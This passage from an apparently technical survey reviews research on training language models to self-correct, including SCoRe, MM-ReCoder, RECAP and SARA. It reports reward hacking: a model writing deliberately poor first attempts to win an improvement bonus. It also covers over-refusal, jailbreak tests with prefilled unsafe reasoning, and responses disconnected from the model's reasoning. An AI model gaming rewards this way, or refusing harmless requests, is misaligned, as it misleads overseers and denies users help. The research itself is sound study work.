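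Finally, the signal has to affect the answer. If the researchers push it back towards 398 during the reasoning, and stop before the model writes its answer, the model should return to 398 more often than it does after a random push of the same size. The researchers should fit separate probes to the model before and after training, because training may change how the model represents the answer. If a probe fails on either version, the information may still be there.

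## Training on corrected mistakes and on second attempts

Researchers can train a model on examples of mistakes followed by corrections, or let it attempt each question twice and reward a better second attempt. Both methods have raised accuracy, but much of the gain has come from better first answers or from models that stopped changing right answers to wrong ones, and less from correcting more wrong answers.

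### Building examples from failed solutions

In *Reflective Recovery*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) built their examples from a model's own failures. They used 3,000 hard mathematics problems and two models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. They made the examples in four steps:

1. The model writes eight solutions to each problem, and a program picks out those with a wrong final answer.
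2. The researchers cut each failed solution in half and discard the second half.
3. The model continues five times from the half that remains.
4. The researchers keep the continuations that reach the right answer.

Each training text then consists of the question x, the first half of a failed solution, and a successful continuation c made of tokens c1 to cm. Training lowers a loss that covers only the continuation:

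loss = −[log p(c1 | x, failed half) + … + log p(cm | x, failed half, c1, …, cm−1)]

The loss masks the failed half, because training on it would make its mistakes more likely.

In *Structured Reasoning for Large Language Models*, Han, Di and colleagues (2026) compared masked with unmasked training, which Chen and colleagues had not done, on a similar kind of data. When they removed the mask from wrong first answers, a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell on every benchmark they tested.

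### How much the corrections contributed

Training on any correct solutions can improve a model, so for comparison, Chen and colleagues trained the same models on an equal number (6,000) of ordinary correct solutions. The table shows average results across seven benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming.

| Model | Before training | Trained on correct solutions | Trained on recoveries |
|---|---|---|---|
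| 7 billion parameters | 42.7% | 45.4% | 46.9% |
| 14 billion parameters | 52.4% | 55.0% | 56.4% |

Training on recoveries did better than training on correct solutions on every benchmark for both models, but about two-thirds of the total improvement also appeared without recoveries. The remaining 1.4 points may not all come from learning to recover. The recovery data probably contained harder problems, because a problem can produce a recovery only if the model sometimes fails it, while correct solutions can also come from easy problems.

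The researchers also didn't check that the first half of each failed solution contained a mistake. If the mistake came later, the example is just a correct solution with its first half masked. Keeping only successful continuations favours such cases, because a model reaches the right answer more easily from a sound start. Cutting the solutions at three-quarters of their length should include more of the mistakes. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the later cut raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 56.7% to 60.0%, but lowered it on five of the other six benchmarks.

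Chen and colleagues also report that recoveries keep helping as the training set grows, but only if the data includes a second round, made from solutions that had failed again in step 3. On AIME 2025, accuracy fell from 35.3% to 30.0% when they increased the number of correct solutions from 8,000 to 10,000. Accuracy also fell with first-round recoveries alone, from 40.0% to 33.3%, but with both rounds it reached 43.3% at the larger size.

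As evidence that the model had learned to correct itself, Chen and colleagues counted phrases in its reasoning on AIME 2024. It wrote "I was wrong" 88 times and "reconsider" 66 times, compared with 60 and 29 times for the model trained on correct solutions. Reasoning models often write such phrases without changing their answer, so the counts don't show that the model fixed more mistakes. Chen and colleagues didn't test it on inserted errors, as Tsui did after fine-tuning a model on 5,306 correction traces.

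### Preferring a correction to the next wrong step

*Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) uses single steps whose errors are already labelled, because a half-finished solution may contain several mistakes or none. It applies direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of texts to make the preferred text more likely relative to the other.

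In the first stage, the model is given a correct partial solution and learns to prefer a right next step to a wrong one. In the second, the text already includes the wrong step, and the model learns to prefer a correction to a step that builds on the error. After "17 × 4 = 58", for example, the preferred text might be "The previous step is incorrect. 17 × 4 = 68", and the rejected text might be "340 + 58 = 398". The wrong step is only context, so the model doesn't learn to produce it.

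The researchers trained seven models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. Using the first stage alone as the comparison shows how much the corrections added:

| Average gain over the original models | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 0.9 points | 0.3 points |
| Both stages | 1.1 points | 0.7 points |
| Both stages, with GPT-4o's explanations of the errors | 1.4 points | 0.9 points |

On MATH, a set of competition problems, most of the gain from the basic method came from writing better steps in the first place. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 51.0% on MATH, compared with 48.5% and 48.7% for two versions trained with earlier self-correction methods, although it flagged only 33% of its wrong steps and they flagged 50% and 55%. Flagging more errors therefore does not by itself make a model more accurate. The paper's "self-correction rate" is hard to interpret because the paper defines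 it as the accuracy of solutions that contain a correction but discusses it as the frequency of corrections.

Lee, Oh and colleagues (2025) used preference pairs in *ReVISE* to teach a model when to revise. After its first answer, the model writes a special token that either ends the reply or begins a second attempt. It first learns to stop after right answers and continue after wrong ones. It then learns to write a correct second attempt, using solutions from the training data as examples.

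The 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way scored 33.6% on 500 MATH problems, compared with 30.8% after fine-tuning on correct solutions. *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models* (2025) points out that *ReVISE* handles only a single revision because its training examples never go beyond a second attempt.

### Two reasons why imitation fell short

In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave the main argument for using reinforcement learning instead of imitation. Their method, SCoRe, produced one of the first clear gains from revision without outside feedback. A year earlier, Huang and colleagues had found that such revision usually lowered accuracy.

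Kumar and colleagues first tried supervised fine-tuning on Gemini 1.5 Flash. They had the model answer 500 MATH problems, then told it that its solution might contain an error and asked it to correct any it found. The last two columns give shares of all 500 problems.

| Training | First attempt right | Second attempt right | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
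| The model's own successful corrections | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| Wrong answers paired with right ones | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| The same, plus pairs of right answers | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

The researchers identified two causes of failure. One was that the mistakes in the training data differed from those the model made after training. As training on paired answers went on, the model got better at correcting a fixed set of first answers written by its original version, but worse at correcting its own new first answers.

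The same thing happened with code. A Gemini 1.0 Pro model trained on paired answers repaired 59.8% of faulty programs written by PaLM 2, an older Google model, almost as many as the 60.6% repaired with SCoRe. But its accuracy fell from 56.1% to 54.3% when it revised its own programs, a weakness that testing it only on another model's mistakes would not have shown.

The other cause was what Kumar and colleagues call behaviour collapse, where the model learns to leave its first answer almost unchanged. The fourth row of the table shows the extreme case, in which a model trained on data that included pairs of right answers never corrected a wrong answer or made a right one wrong. Yang and colleagues had found that similar mixed data worked well for Llama2-7B, but mostly on questions with a few fixed options, where corrections are easier to learn than in full mathematical solutions.

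### Why rewarding only the final answer isn't enough

Reinforcement learning samples mistakes from the current model, which deals with the first cause but not the second. Suppose the reward is 1 for a right second attempt and 0 for a wrong one. A model gets a reward of 1 whether it answers 398 and corrects it to 408 or answers 408 and repeats it. On the training questions, learning to answer well at once and repeat the answer is as good as learning to revise, and it is easier.

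Kumar and colleagues saw this happen. Both attempts became more accurate during training, but the gap between them did not grow, and the model soon stopped changing its answer on the second attempt in most cases.

SCoRe tries to prevent this in two stages. In the first, it rewards only the second attempt and penalises the model if its first attempts drift away from those of the original model. The model can't then earn more by improving its first answers, so it has to learn to improve on them. In the second stage, SCoRe rewards both attempts and adds a bonus for progress between them. If r1 and r2 are 1 for a right attempt and 0 for a wrong one, the reward for the second attempt is:

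second reward = r2 + α × (r2 − r1)

The researchers set α to 10, which gives these rewards, leaving out a small penalty for drifting from the original model:

| Outcome | First attempt | Second attempt, no bonus | Second attempt, with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, then wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong, then right | 0 | 1 | 1 + 10 = 11 |
| Right, then right | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Right, then wrong | 1 | 0 | 0 − 10 = −10 |

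The bonus rewards a correction far more than a repeated right answer, and heavily penalizes changing a right answer to a wrong one. Without it, accuracy on the second attempt was 62.6% instead of 64.4%. Skipping the first stage lowered that accuracy to 61.4%.

### What stops a model from starting badly on purpose

If the two rewards were added together, a wrong answer followed by a right one would earn 11, while two right answers would earn only 2. The model could then get a higher reward by giving a wrong first answer and "correcting" it. SCoRe seems to avoid this by crediting each attempt only with its own reward. The tokens of the first attempt earn 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, regardless of the second attempt, so the bonus does not reinforce a wrong first answer.

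This protection depends on a setting called the discount factor, γ, which controls how much of the second reward also counts towards the first attempt:

credit for first attempt = r1 + γ × second reward

With α at 10, a wrong first answer that the model then corrects would earn 11γ, and a right first answer that it keeps would earn 1 + γ. The wrong first answer would earn more whenever γ was above 0.1. SCoRe sets γ to 0. Kumar and colleagues also tried a γ of 0.8 with α lowered to 1. A corrected wrong answer then earns 1.6 and a kept right answer earns 1.8, so the model still had nothing to gain from starting with a wrong answer, and it went back to leaving its answers unchanged.

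First-attempt accuracy shows no sign of bad starts in SCoRe either. It rose on MATH and fell by only two problems on the code benchmark HumanEval, from 53.7% to 52.4%.

### Where SCoRe's gains came from

The paper's main reported gains are 15.6 points on MATH and 9.1 on HumanEval. Each is the difference training made to the change in score between the first and second attempts. On MATH, the original Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 11.2 points lower on its second attempt than on its first, while the trained model scored 4.4 points higher, a difference of 15.6.

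Very little of this gain came from fixing more mistakes. Out of 500 problems, the trained model fixed 29 wrong answers and the original fixed 23, which accounts for 1.2 points. The other 14.4 points came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones, 7 instead of 79. The prompt may have caused many of those 79, since it suggested there might be an error whether or not there was one. SCoRe mainly taught the model to keep a right answer when prompted this way. That is part of revising well, but a smaller achievement than one might assume from the headline number.

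The HumanEval result is better evidence that training can improve error correction. Kumar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.0 Pro on a different set of programming problems, then tested it on HumanEval's 164. The number of wrong programs it fixed rose from 13 to 25, and the number of correct programs it broke fell from 8 to 5. First attempts did not improve, so nearly all of the gain came from revision, mostly from new fixes, though the trained model fixed only 12 more programs than before.

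SCoRe's final score can fairly be compared with that of a model trained with the same kind of reinforcement learning to answer only once. On MATH, that model scored 61.8% on its first attempt, 2.6 points below SCoRe's score after two attempts. Two attempts take more computation than one, but the extra computation seems to have been worthwhile. When the researchers sampled 32 solutions per problem and took the most common answer, accuracy rose by 7.4 points. When they instead sampled 16 first attempts and 16 revisions of them, it rose by 10.5 points.

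### A bonus that rewarded bad first attempts

In *MM-ReCoder*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran into the problem that SCoRe had avoided. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write code that reproduces a chart from an image. After its first attempt, the model sees the chart that its code produced, or an error message if the code crashed, and tries again. The model revises with outside feedback, but the choice of rewards is much the same.

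The researchers used GRPO, which compares a group of rollouts for the same question. In one version, each of the eight rollouts had its own first and second attempts, and one reward covered both. In another, all eight shared the same first attempt, and training adjusted only the second. The scores in the table, out of 100, measure how closely the chart's type, layout, text and colours match the original.

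| Training | First score | Second score | Charts improved | Charts made worse | Code repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both attempts | 81.8 | 83.9 | 3.4% | 2.6% | 46.9% |
| Both attempts, with a bonus for improving | 66.7 | 84.3 | 87.5% | 2.3% | 0.3% |
| Shared first attempt | 79.8 | 82.6 | 14.4% | 8.4% | 16.8% |
| Shared first attempt, then both attempts | 83.7 | 86.0 | 12.1% | 8.2% | 21.6% |

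The bonus made the model write very poor first attempts and then improve them. The reward ignored the first attempt's score, so it did not penalize a bad start, and GRPO gave the whole rollout a single advantage, so the bonus reinforced the bad start along with the improvement. This model would look successful if judged only by its final score or its rate of improvement. When Tang and colleagues made the first attempt's score count for half as much as the second's, both the bad starts and the improvement disappeared, and the model repeated its code 55.6% of the time.

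Sharing the first attempt across rollouts works better because a rollout can then outscore the others only by making a better revision. When rollouts start with different charts, one can outscore the others by starting with a better chart and repeating it. Tang and colleagues suggest that models repeat themselves because their early revisions usually make a working chart worse, so repeating the chart is safer.

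For the finished model, the researchers added a reward based on another model's assessment of the chart. They also trained a version to make only one attempt, which scored 84.3. The two-attempt model scored 83.5 on its first attempt and 84.8 on its second, half a point better than the one-attempt version. Much of the improvement between attempts came from repairing code that had crashed. On charts that the model drew successfully both times, the second attempt added only 0.3 points, whereas the base model's second attempt had lowered scores on such charts by 0.36 points.

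### Making a right first answer the best outcome

Han and colleagues designed a reward that discourages both bad starts and needless changes. Their model writes an answer, judges whether it is right, and revises it only if it judges it wrong, all in a single output. The first stage of reinforcement learning rewards right answers and accurate judgements. The second rewards the final answer and subtracts a penalty for each kind of revision. Leaving out a small reward for correct formatting, the values they used give these totals:

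| First answer | What the model does | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Keeps it | 1.0 |
| Wrong | Revises it, now right | 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 |
| Right | Revises it, still right | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 |
| Wrong | Keeps it | 0 |
| Wrong | Revises it, still wrong | 0 − 0.3 = −0.3 |
| Right | Revises it, now wrong | 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 |

A successful correction earns slightly less than a right first answer, so the model gains nothing by starting with a wrong one. If the first answer is certainly wrong and the model has a probability p of fixing it, revising earns 0.9p − 0.3(1 − p) on average. Keeping the answer earns 0, so revising is better only if p is above 25%. If the answer might be right, p must be higher. The reward therefore discourages revising without good reason, while SCoRe does the opposite by giving a large bonus for corrections.

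Training made the models much better at judging their own answers. For Qwen2.5-7B, supervised fine-tuning on structured examples raised the share of correct judgements on mathematics problems from 56.3% to 71.7%, and the first stage of reinforcement learning then raised it to 87.1%. The effect on final accuracy was smaller. That model averaged 48.0% over eight benchmarks with the full method, compared with 46.6% with GRPO that rewarded only the final answer. The advantage for the other two models was 0.7 and 2.6 points.

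These scores cover only final answers, so they don't show how much revision contributed. The second stage raised the average for Qwen2.5-7B from 43.9% to 48.0%, but it also continued to train the first answer. Outputs became shorter, by nearly half for the 3-billion-parameter model on 500 MATH problems, which suggests it learned to skip unnecessary checks.

### Turning each failed attempt into its own exercise

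If a model answers wrong twice and then right, standard reinforcement learning rewards the whole series, which makes the two wrong answers more likely along with the right one. *REVES* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) splits such a series into separate exercises.

At the start of each round of training, the current model attempts each problem up to a fixed number of times, seeing its previous attempt and some feedback each time. The researchers discard problems that the model solves on the first attempt or never solves. They turn every attempt at the remaining problems into two new prompts, one asking the model to improve the attempt and one asking whether it is correct. The model then trains on these prompts and the original problems, with each reply rewarded separately. This trains the model to recover from wrong attempts and no longer makes those attempts more likely.

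Liu and colleagues call the failed attempts "near misses", but any failed attempt counts if the model later solves the problem, however wrong the attempt was. The correct final attempt in each series also goes into the new prompts, which gives the model some practice at keeping a right answer.

The method rests on a simple breakdown of success over several attempts:

chance of success = sum over attempts of (chance that the problem is still unsolved × chance that this attempt solves it)

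Suppose a model solves half of its problems at the first attempt, and each of two revisions has a 20% chance of solving a problem that is still unsolved. After both revisions, it has solved 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.68 of the problems. If training raises the chance for each revision to 40%, the total becomes 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.82, although the first attempt is no better. Two models with the same first-attempt accuracy can therefore differ widely in accuracy after revision, and a reward for single answers doesn't measure this difference.

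On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, *REVES* scored 6.5 points higher than reinforcement learning on single answers and 4.0 points higher than standard training on whole series of attempts. The second figure better measures what splitting up the series adds, since both methods train the model to revise. But the model could run its programs on public test cases after each attempt, so it didn't have to notice its own mistakes. It also stopped once it had a correct program, which left little chance of changing a right answer to a wrong one. The gain is evidence that training can make models better at repairing a known failure, which is the easier part of revision.

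## Starting training from wrong reasoning written by another model

Researchers can also train a model on another model's mistakes. In RECAP, they insert the other model's bad reasoning at the start of a rollout and reward the model being trained if its final response is still good. This made two models much safer than the same reinforcement learning did without wrong starts. But some of the improvement seems to come from the models ignoring the written reasoning instead of revising it.

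### How a bad start steers a model

In *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) first measured how closely models follow reasoning they did not write. A small, unsafe model wrote reasoning for 313 harmful requests. The researchers inserted the first 200 words of this reasoning into the reasoning of larger models, and GPT-4o judged whether the final responses were safe. For a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, the share of safe responses fell from 72.2% to 35.1%.

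When the small model continued from the 32-billion-parameter model's reasoning, its share of safe responses rose from 14.0% to 51.1%. Qwen3-4B, which was safer than both (95.2%), became less safe when it continued from either model's reasoning. Models apparently tend to take on the quality of the reasoning they continue. Continuing from the small model's reasoning also lowered the larger model's accuracy on MATH500, a mathematics benchmark, from 89.8% to 82.8%.

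### What RECAP trains and what it leaves out

RECAP stands for "Robust Safety Alignment via Counter-Aligned Prefilling". "Counter-aligned" means that the inserted reasoning leads away from the response the researchers want. For a harmful request, the reasoning begins as if the model intended to help. For a harmless request that sounds dangerous, it begins with reasons to refuse. A model that continues in the same direction gets a low reward.

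Peng and colleagues prepared these wrong starts before training. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters generated five pieces of reasoning for each harmful request, and a safety classifier selected an unsafe one, or the least safe if none was unsafe. To get over-cautious reasoning, the researchers fine-tuned the same model on safety examples until it often refused harmless requests too. They used the first 500 words of each piece.

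They then trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and a Qwen model with 14 billion, both of which DeepSeek had distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The 5,000 training prompts were 1,000 harmful requests, 1,000 harmless requests that models tend to refuse, and 3,000 mathematics problems. About half of the requests had a wrong start, but none of the mathematics problems did. The reward depended only on the prompt and the final response, not on the reasoning.

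The training algorithm was DAPO, a variant of GRPO that calculates advantages in the same way. For each token, it compares the probability under the model being trained with the probability under the version that sampled the rollout:

ratio = new probability of the token / old probability of the token

objective = (1 / N) × sum of min(ratio × advantage, limited ratio × advantage)

The limited ratio is the ratio kept between 0.8 and 1.28, which stops a single update from changing the model too much. The sum covers the tokens after the wrong start in all the rollouts for a prompt, and N is the number of those tokens. If the inserted reasoning takes up the first 600 tokens, the sum begins at token 601.

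This masks the inserted words, so a successful recovery doesn't also reinforce the unsafe reasoning before it.

### One harmless request in four rollouts

Suppose a user asks, "How do I kill a Python process?" This means stopping a program, but the inserted reasoning is that the request is unsafe and the model should refuse. RECAP samples 16 rollouts per prompt. For harmless requests like this one, each rollout gets a reward of 1 for helping, 0 for refusing and 0.5 if it is unclear which the model did.

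| Rollout | What the model does after the wrong start | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Agrees that the request is unsafe and refuses | 0 | −0.90 |
| B | Adds more reasons for caution and refuses | 0 | −0.90 |
| C | Gives vague advice that may or may not help | 0.5 | 0.30 |
| D | Realises that "kill" means ending a program and explains how | 1 | 1.51 |

The mean reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.415, which gives the advantages in the last column. Training makes the model's own words in rollout D more likely and those in A and B less likely.

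DAPO discards groups in which every rollout is a refusal or every rollout earns a high reward, so the method depends on the model sometimes recovering from the wrong start on its own.

Suppose another rollout keeps arguing for a refusal but then explains how to stop the program anyway. It would earn the same reward as D, so the reward is the same whether a model finds the flaw in the reasoning or ignores the reasoning when it answers.

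Peng and colleagues give an example for this request that falls somewhere in between. In its reasoning, the trained model writes that it should refuse and won't provide instructions, but then turns to "alternative solutions". Its final response explains how to stop the process, although it never calls the refusal a mistake in the printed excerpts.

### Results compared with ordinary reinforcement learning

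The main comparison is with models that Peng and colleagues trained on the same prompts with the same algorithm, but without wrong starts ("plain training" in the table). WildJailbreak and Fortress contain jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request to get around a model's safety training. XSTest contains harmless requests that sound dangerous. All figures are percentages, averaged over three runs.

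| Test | 8B before | 8B plain training | 8B RECAP | 14B before | 14B plain training | 14B RECAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe on harmful requests | 57.83 | 96.81 | 99.68 | 68.69 | 99.04 | 99.04 |
| Safe on the same requests from a wrong start | 45.05 | 79.23 | 98.70 | 49.20 | 80.51 | 98.08 |
| Safe on WildJailbreak | 24.40 | 72.90 | 88.75 | 34.40 | 77.60 | 91.65 |
| Safe on Fortress | 60.83 | 68.86 | 86.84 | 57.91 | 67.85 | 80.17 |
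| Helpful on XSTest | 90.40 | 78.00 | 91.87 | 96.00 | 96.80 | 96.80 |
| Right on MATH500 | 81.00 | 82.20 | 83.60 | 86.40 | 88.80 | 90.00 |

Plain training made both models safe on ordinary harmful requests, but about a fifth of their responses were unsafe after a wrong start. RECAP reduced that share to 1–2%. The wrong starts used in training and testing came from different models, but those models belonged to the same family.

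On XSTest, the 8-billion-parameter model scores almost 14 points higher with RECAP than with plain training, mainly because plain training made it refuse far more often. The model was already helpful on 90.40% of the requests before any training, and RECAP added only 1.47 points. Plain training didn't make the 14-billion-parameter model over-cautious, and RECAP gave it no advantage on XSTest.

The size of this lead also depends on the type of reward. When the reward was safe-or-unsafe instead of a continuous score, the smaller model scored 89.20% with plain training and 95.20% with RECAP. The improvement in safety is more consistent, and human judges confirmed it, rating 92.8% of RECAP's responses safe in a sample of 250, compared with 82.0% for plain training.

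### How many prompts to prefill, and with what

In further experiments, Peng and colleagues trained the smaller model on the 2,000 requests without the mathematics problems, and used wrong starts only for harmful requests. They varied how many of those requests had one:

| Harmful requests with a wrong start | Safe from a wrong start | Safe on WildJailbreak | Safe on Fortress | Helpful on XSTest |
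|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.54% | 69.15% | 71.32% | 90.40% |
| 25% | 95.21% | 67.15% | 71.92% | 96.00% |
| 50% | 96.46% | 79.25% | 80.40% | 92.00% |
| 75% | 96.81% | 85.79% | 85.18% | 91.16% |
| 100% | 97.44% | 80.40% | 82.66% | 89.80% |

Peng and colleagues chose to use a wrong start for 50% of harmful requests as the best balance between safety and helpfulness, although 75% was safer on both sets of jailbreaks. Using one for every harmful request was less safe on jailbreaks than 75%, but still much safer than using none. They suggest that a model trained only on wrong starts doesn't learn to begin safe reasoning by itself. The same model did best when tested with a wrong start, which fits this explanation.

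Longer wrong starts also helped, up to a point. Increasing their length from 100 to 500 words raised safety on WildJailbreak from 73.85% to 83.71%. At 700 words, safety fell to 80.55%, and helpfulness on XSTest fell from 91.20% to 86.80%.

One experiment replaced the unsafe reasoning with safe reasoning for the same harmful requests, and the resulting model was less safe than one trained with no inserted reasoning. On harmful requests without a prefill, it gave safe responses 71.88% of the time, compared with 97.44% after training with no inserted reasoning and 98.05% after training with unsafe reasoning. When the response was prefilled with a wrong start, the rates were 57.83%, 82.42% and 96.81%, respectively.

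When the inserted reasoning is already safe, the model can earn the reward just by continuing it, so it gets little practice at judging the request. DAPO probably also discarded many groups of rollouts that began this way, since all the rollouts in them would have scored well. RECAP therefore helps because the model has to depart from the inserted reasoning, not because it sees more reasoning about safety.

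Every wrong start in RECAP is wrong in a predictable direction, so a model could earn the full reward on prefilled prompts by always doing the opposite of what the inserted reasoning recommends. Similarly, when Yang and colleagues trained Llama2-7B only on wrong first answers, it learned to change nearly every answer. RECAP's prompts without prefills give the model practice at following its own reasoning, which should limit this habit. This could be tested directly by inserting good reasoning after training and measuring how often the model abandons it. Some newer methods use starting answers that are sometimes right, so a model can't succeed by always reversing them.

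### Transfer to other prompts and models

RECAP's improvements on WildJailbreak and Fortress are evidence that the training transfers, because those tests insert no reasoning. Peng and colleagues also tried five attacks not used in training. Some disguised the request as a different task, some reworded it, and one added text optimised to make the model comply. The smaller model gave safe responses 79% to 88% of the time with RECAP, compared with 52% to 71% with plain training.

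The wrong starts don't need to come from a model in the same family. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with unsafe reasoning from either a Qwen or a Llama model:

| Training of Qwen3-4B | Safe from a wrong start | Safe on WildJailbreak | Helpful on XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 80.21% | 80.72% | 72.11% |
| RECAP with reasoning from a Qwen model | 99.68% | 90.65% | 91.00% |
| RECAP with reasoning from a Llama model | 99.68% | 89.88% | 91.15% |

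Researchers could therefore write one set of wrong starts and reuse it for several models. But RECAP's advantage over plain training may not hold for every model. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained their own versions for *Self-ReSET*, and RECAP improved resistance to jailbreaks more than plain training did for a distilled Llama model but not for Qwen3-8B.

RECAP also didn't reduce accuracy in mathematics. Over three training runs, the smaller model's accuracy on MATH500 was 84.3% with RECAP and 83.1% with plain training. But the model wasn't given any wrong mathematical reasoning in those tests, so they don't show whether learning to recover from unsafe reasoning helps a model recover from a wrong calculation.

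### Revising the reasoning or disregarding it

Peng and colleagues also replaced all of the model's reasoning with unsafe reasoning and made it write its final response immediately, with no chance to revise the reasoning. The smaller model still gave a safe response 98.08% of the time after RECAP, compared with 70.29% after plain training. For the larger model, the figures were 96.49% and 73.48%.

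These safety scores are only 0.6 points lower for the smaller RECAP model and 1.6 points lower for the larger one than in the earlier test, where the models could continue reasoning after the wrong start. The comparison is rough because the inserted passages may have differed between the tests, but it suggests that the models rarely needed to correct their written reasoning to give a safe response.

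Ignoring suspicious reasoning can be sensible, because the request alone is usually enough to show that a model should refuse. The model may also judge the reasoning internally while it writes the response. But a model that has learned to refuse regardless of what its reasoning contains has a narrower skill than one that can find and correct a mistake.

RECAP made models question their reasoning more often. GPT-4o checked whether the larger model revised an earlier claim or recognised that something it had written was unsafe. When the model started from wrong reasoning, GPT-4o found this in 83.4% of cases with RECAP and 59.7% with plain training. On WildJailbreak, where the model wrote all of its own reasoning, the figures were 74.2% and 43.9%.

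About 69% of the first reflections came after the first quarter of the model's own reasoning, and 12% came in the last quarter, so they weren't just an immediate reaction to the inserted text. In one example, the model first worked out what a disguised request meant, then noticed that helping could be illegal and changed course.

However, the larger model gave safe responses from a wrong start 98.08% of the time but reflected only 83.4% of the time, so in at least 14.7% of cases it responded safely and GPT-4o found no reflection. Even when GPT-4o did find reflection, the reflection may not have caused the safe response.

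Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, tested whether switches in the reasoning affect the final response in four reasoning models, none of them trained with RECAP. They identified points where the reasoning switched between favouring refusal and favouring compliance, cut the reasoning off before and after each switch, and sampled 100 final responses from each cutoff. Depending on the model, 71% to 92% of the switches had no statistically significant effect on how often the model refused.

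In the four models that Ri and colleagues studied, most switches came when the outcome was already nearly certain, with the model refusing at least 95% or at most 5% of the time. The same is probably true of many reflections after RECAP, since the trained models already gave safe responses more than 96% of the time when unsafe reasoning replaced their own, and a reflection can't raise that rate by much. The few switches that mattered in the four models nearly always moved the response in the direction the text suggested, so real revision does occur.

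In *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models*, Zhou, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026) tested RECAP by using it to train a distilled Qwen3 model and the same 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that Peng and colleagues had trained, this time on 2,000 prompts. They scored the reasoning and the final response separately. For the reasoning, they counted how often it included a sentence in which the model recognised the request as harmful and therefore refused, stopped or suggested something safer. The table gives the results from wrong starts.

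| Model | Safe responses, before → after | Reasoning that recognised the harm, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | 87.86% → 99.40% | 53.40% → 57.80% |
| Qwen2, 14 billion parameters | 53.67% → 99.04% | 32.90% → 70.90% |

Nearly all of the smaller model's responses became safe while its reasoning changed little, which looks much more like disregarding the reasoning than revising it. The larger model's recognition of harm rose by 38 points, so it learned to reason differently, but at least 28% of its outputs still ended safely without a sentence recognising the harm.

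Reasoning can be safe without such a sentence, so Zhou and colleagues also used a broader measure, which counted reasoning as safe if it contained such a sentence or if a safety classifier labeled the whole text safe. By this measure, the reasoning and the response still differed in safety in 29% of cases for the smaller model and 19% for the larger one. Almost every response was safe, so nearly all of these cases must have had unsafe reasoning and a safe response.

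The two agreed about 96% of the time in a different test without wrong starts. The mismatch therefore seems to arise mainly when someone inserts the reasoning, and may be weaker evidence of how the model behaves when it writes its own.

Zhou and colleagues then tried rewarding the reasoning as well as the response. For harmful requests, their method, SARA, used this reward:

reward = ½ × safety of the reasoning × earliness + ½ × safety of the response

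Earliness is 1 minus the share of the reasoning that comes before the first sentence recognising the harm. If 5 of 20 sentences come before it, earliness is 0.75. If no sentence recognises the harm, earliness is 0. For the smaller model, SARA had a higher rate of harm recognition than RECAP (75.1% versus 57.8%) but a lower rate of safe responses (97.4% versus 99.4%).

This shows that the reasoning can still be improved when only the response is rewarded. But finding more sentences that recognise harm doesn't prove that they determine the response, because SARA rewards those sentences directly and the model may just have learned to write them.

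### The same idea in mathematics

A model can't ignore its reasoning as easily in mathematics, where it has no safe default answer like a refusal. It must find the mistake or solve the problem again. In *Can Large Language Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?*, Amjith, Dusad and colleagues (2025) tried this kind of training on mathematics with Qwen3-4B, building on the first version of RECAP, which Peng and colleagues released in October 2025.

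GPT-4o-mini was prompted to write a single wrong step for competition problems. Some steps contained calculation errors, such as a wrong sign or a missing term, and others contained reasoning errors, such as a misapplied rule or an unjustified conclusion. In one example, the step inverted the fraction in the formula for the angles of a regular polygon, giving 252 degrees for each angle of a seven-sided polygon instead of about 129. A model could notice this mistake because no angle in a regular polygon can exceed 180 degrees.

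Amjith and colleagues trained the model with GRPO on 500 problems, giving a reward of 1 for a right final answer and −1 for a wrong one. They compared training with wrong starts to plain training on the same problems, then tested each version on 100 clean problems and 100 with a wrong first step:

| Training | Right on clean problems | Right from a wrong start |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31 | 20 |
| Plain training | 41 | 19 |
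| Calculation errors only | 37 | 21 |
| Reasoning errors only | 38 | 23 |
| Both kinds of error | 41 | 24 |

Training on both kinds of error matched plain training on clean problems and solved five more from a wrong start. For a share p of right answers on n problems, the standard error, which measures how much the result would typically vary by chance, is:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

The standard error is 4.3 points for the score of 24% and 3.9 points for the score of 19%. If the two results were independent, the standard error of their difference would be √(4.3² + 3.9²), or about 5.8 points. The 95% confidence interval for the improvement would then run from about −6 to +16 points, so the result is consistent with a substantial benefit, no effect or a modest loss.

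Comparing the two models problem by problem could give a more precise result, but not a conclusive one. In the best case for the method, both models would give the same results on 95 problems and the model trained on wrong starts would win on the other five. If each model were equally likely to win on each of those five, one of them would win all five 6.25% of the time, which is above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. With independent samples, an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of this size would require about 1,050 test problems per model.

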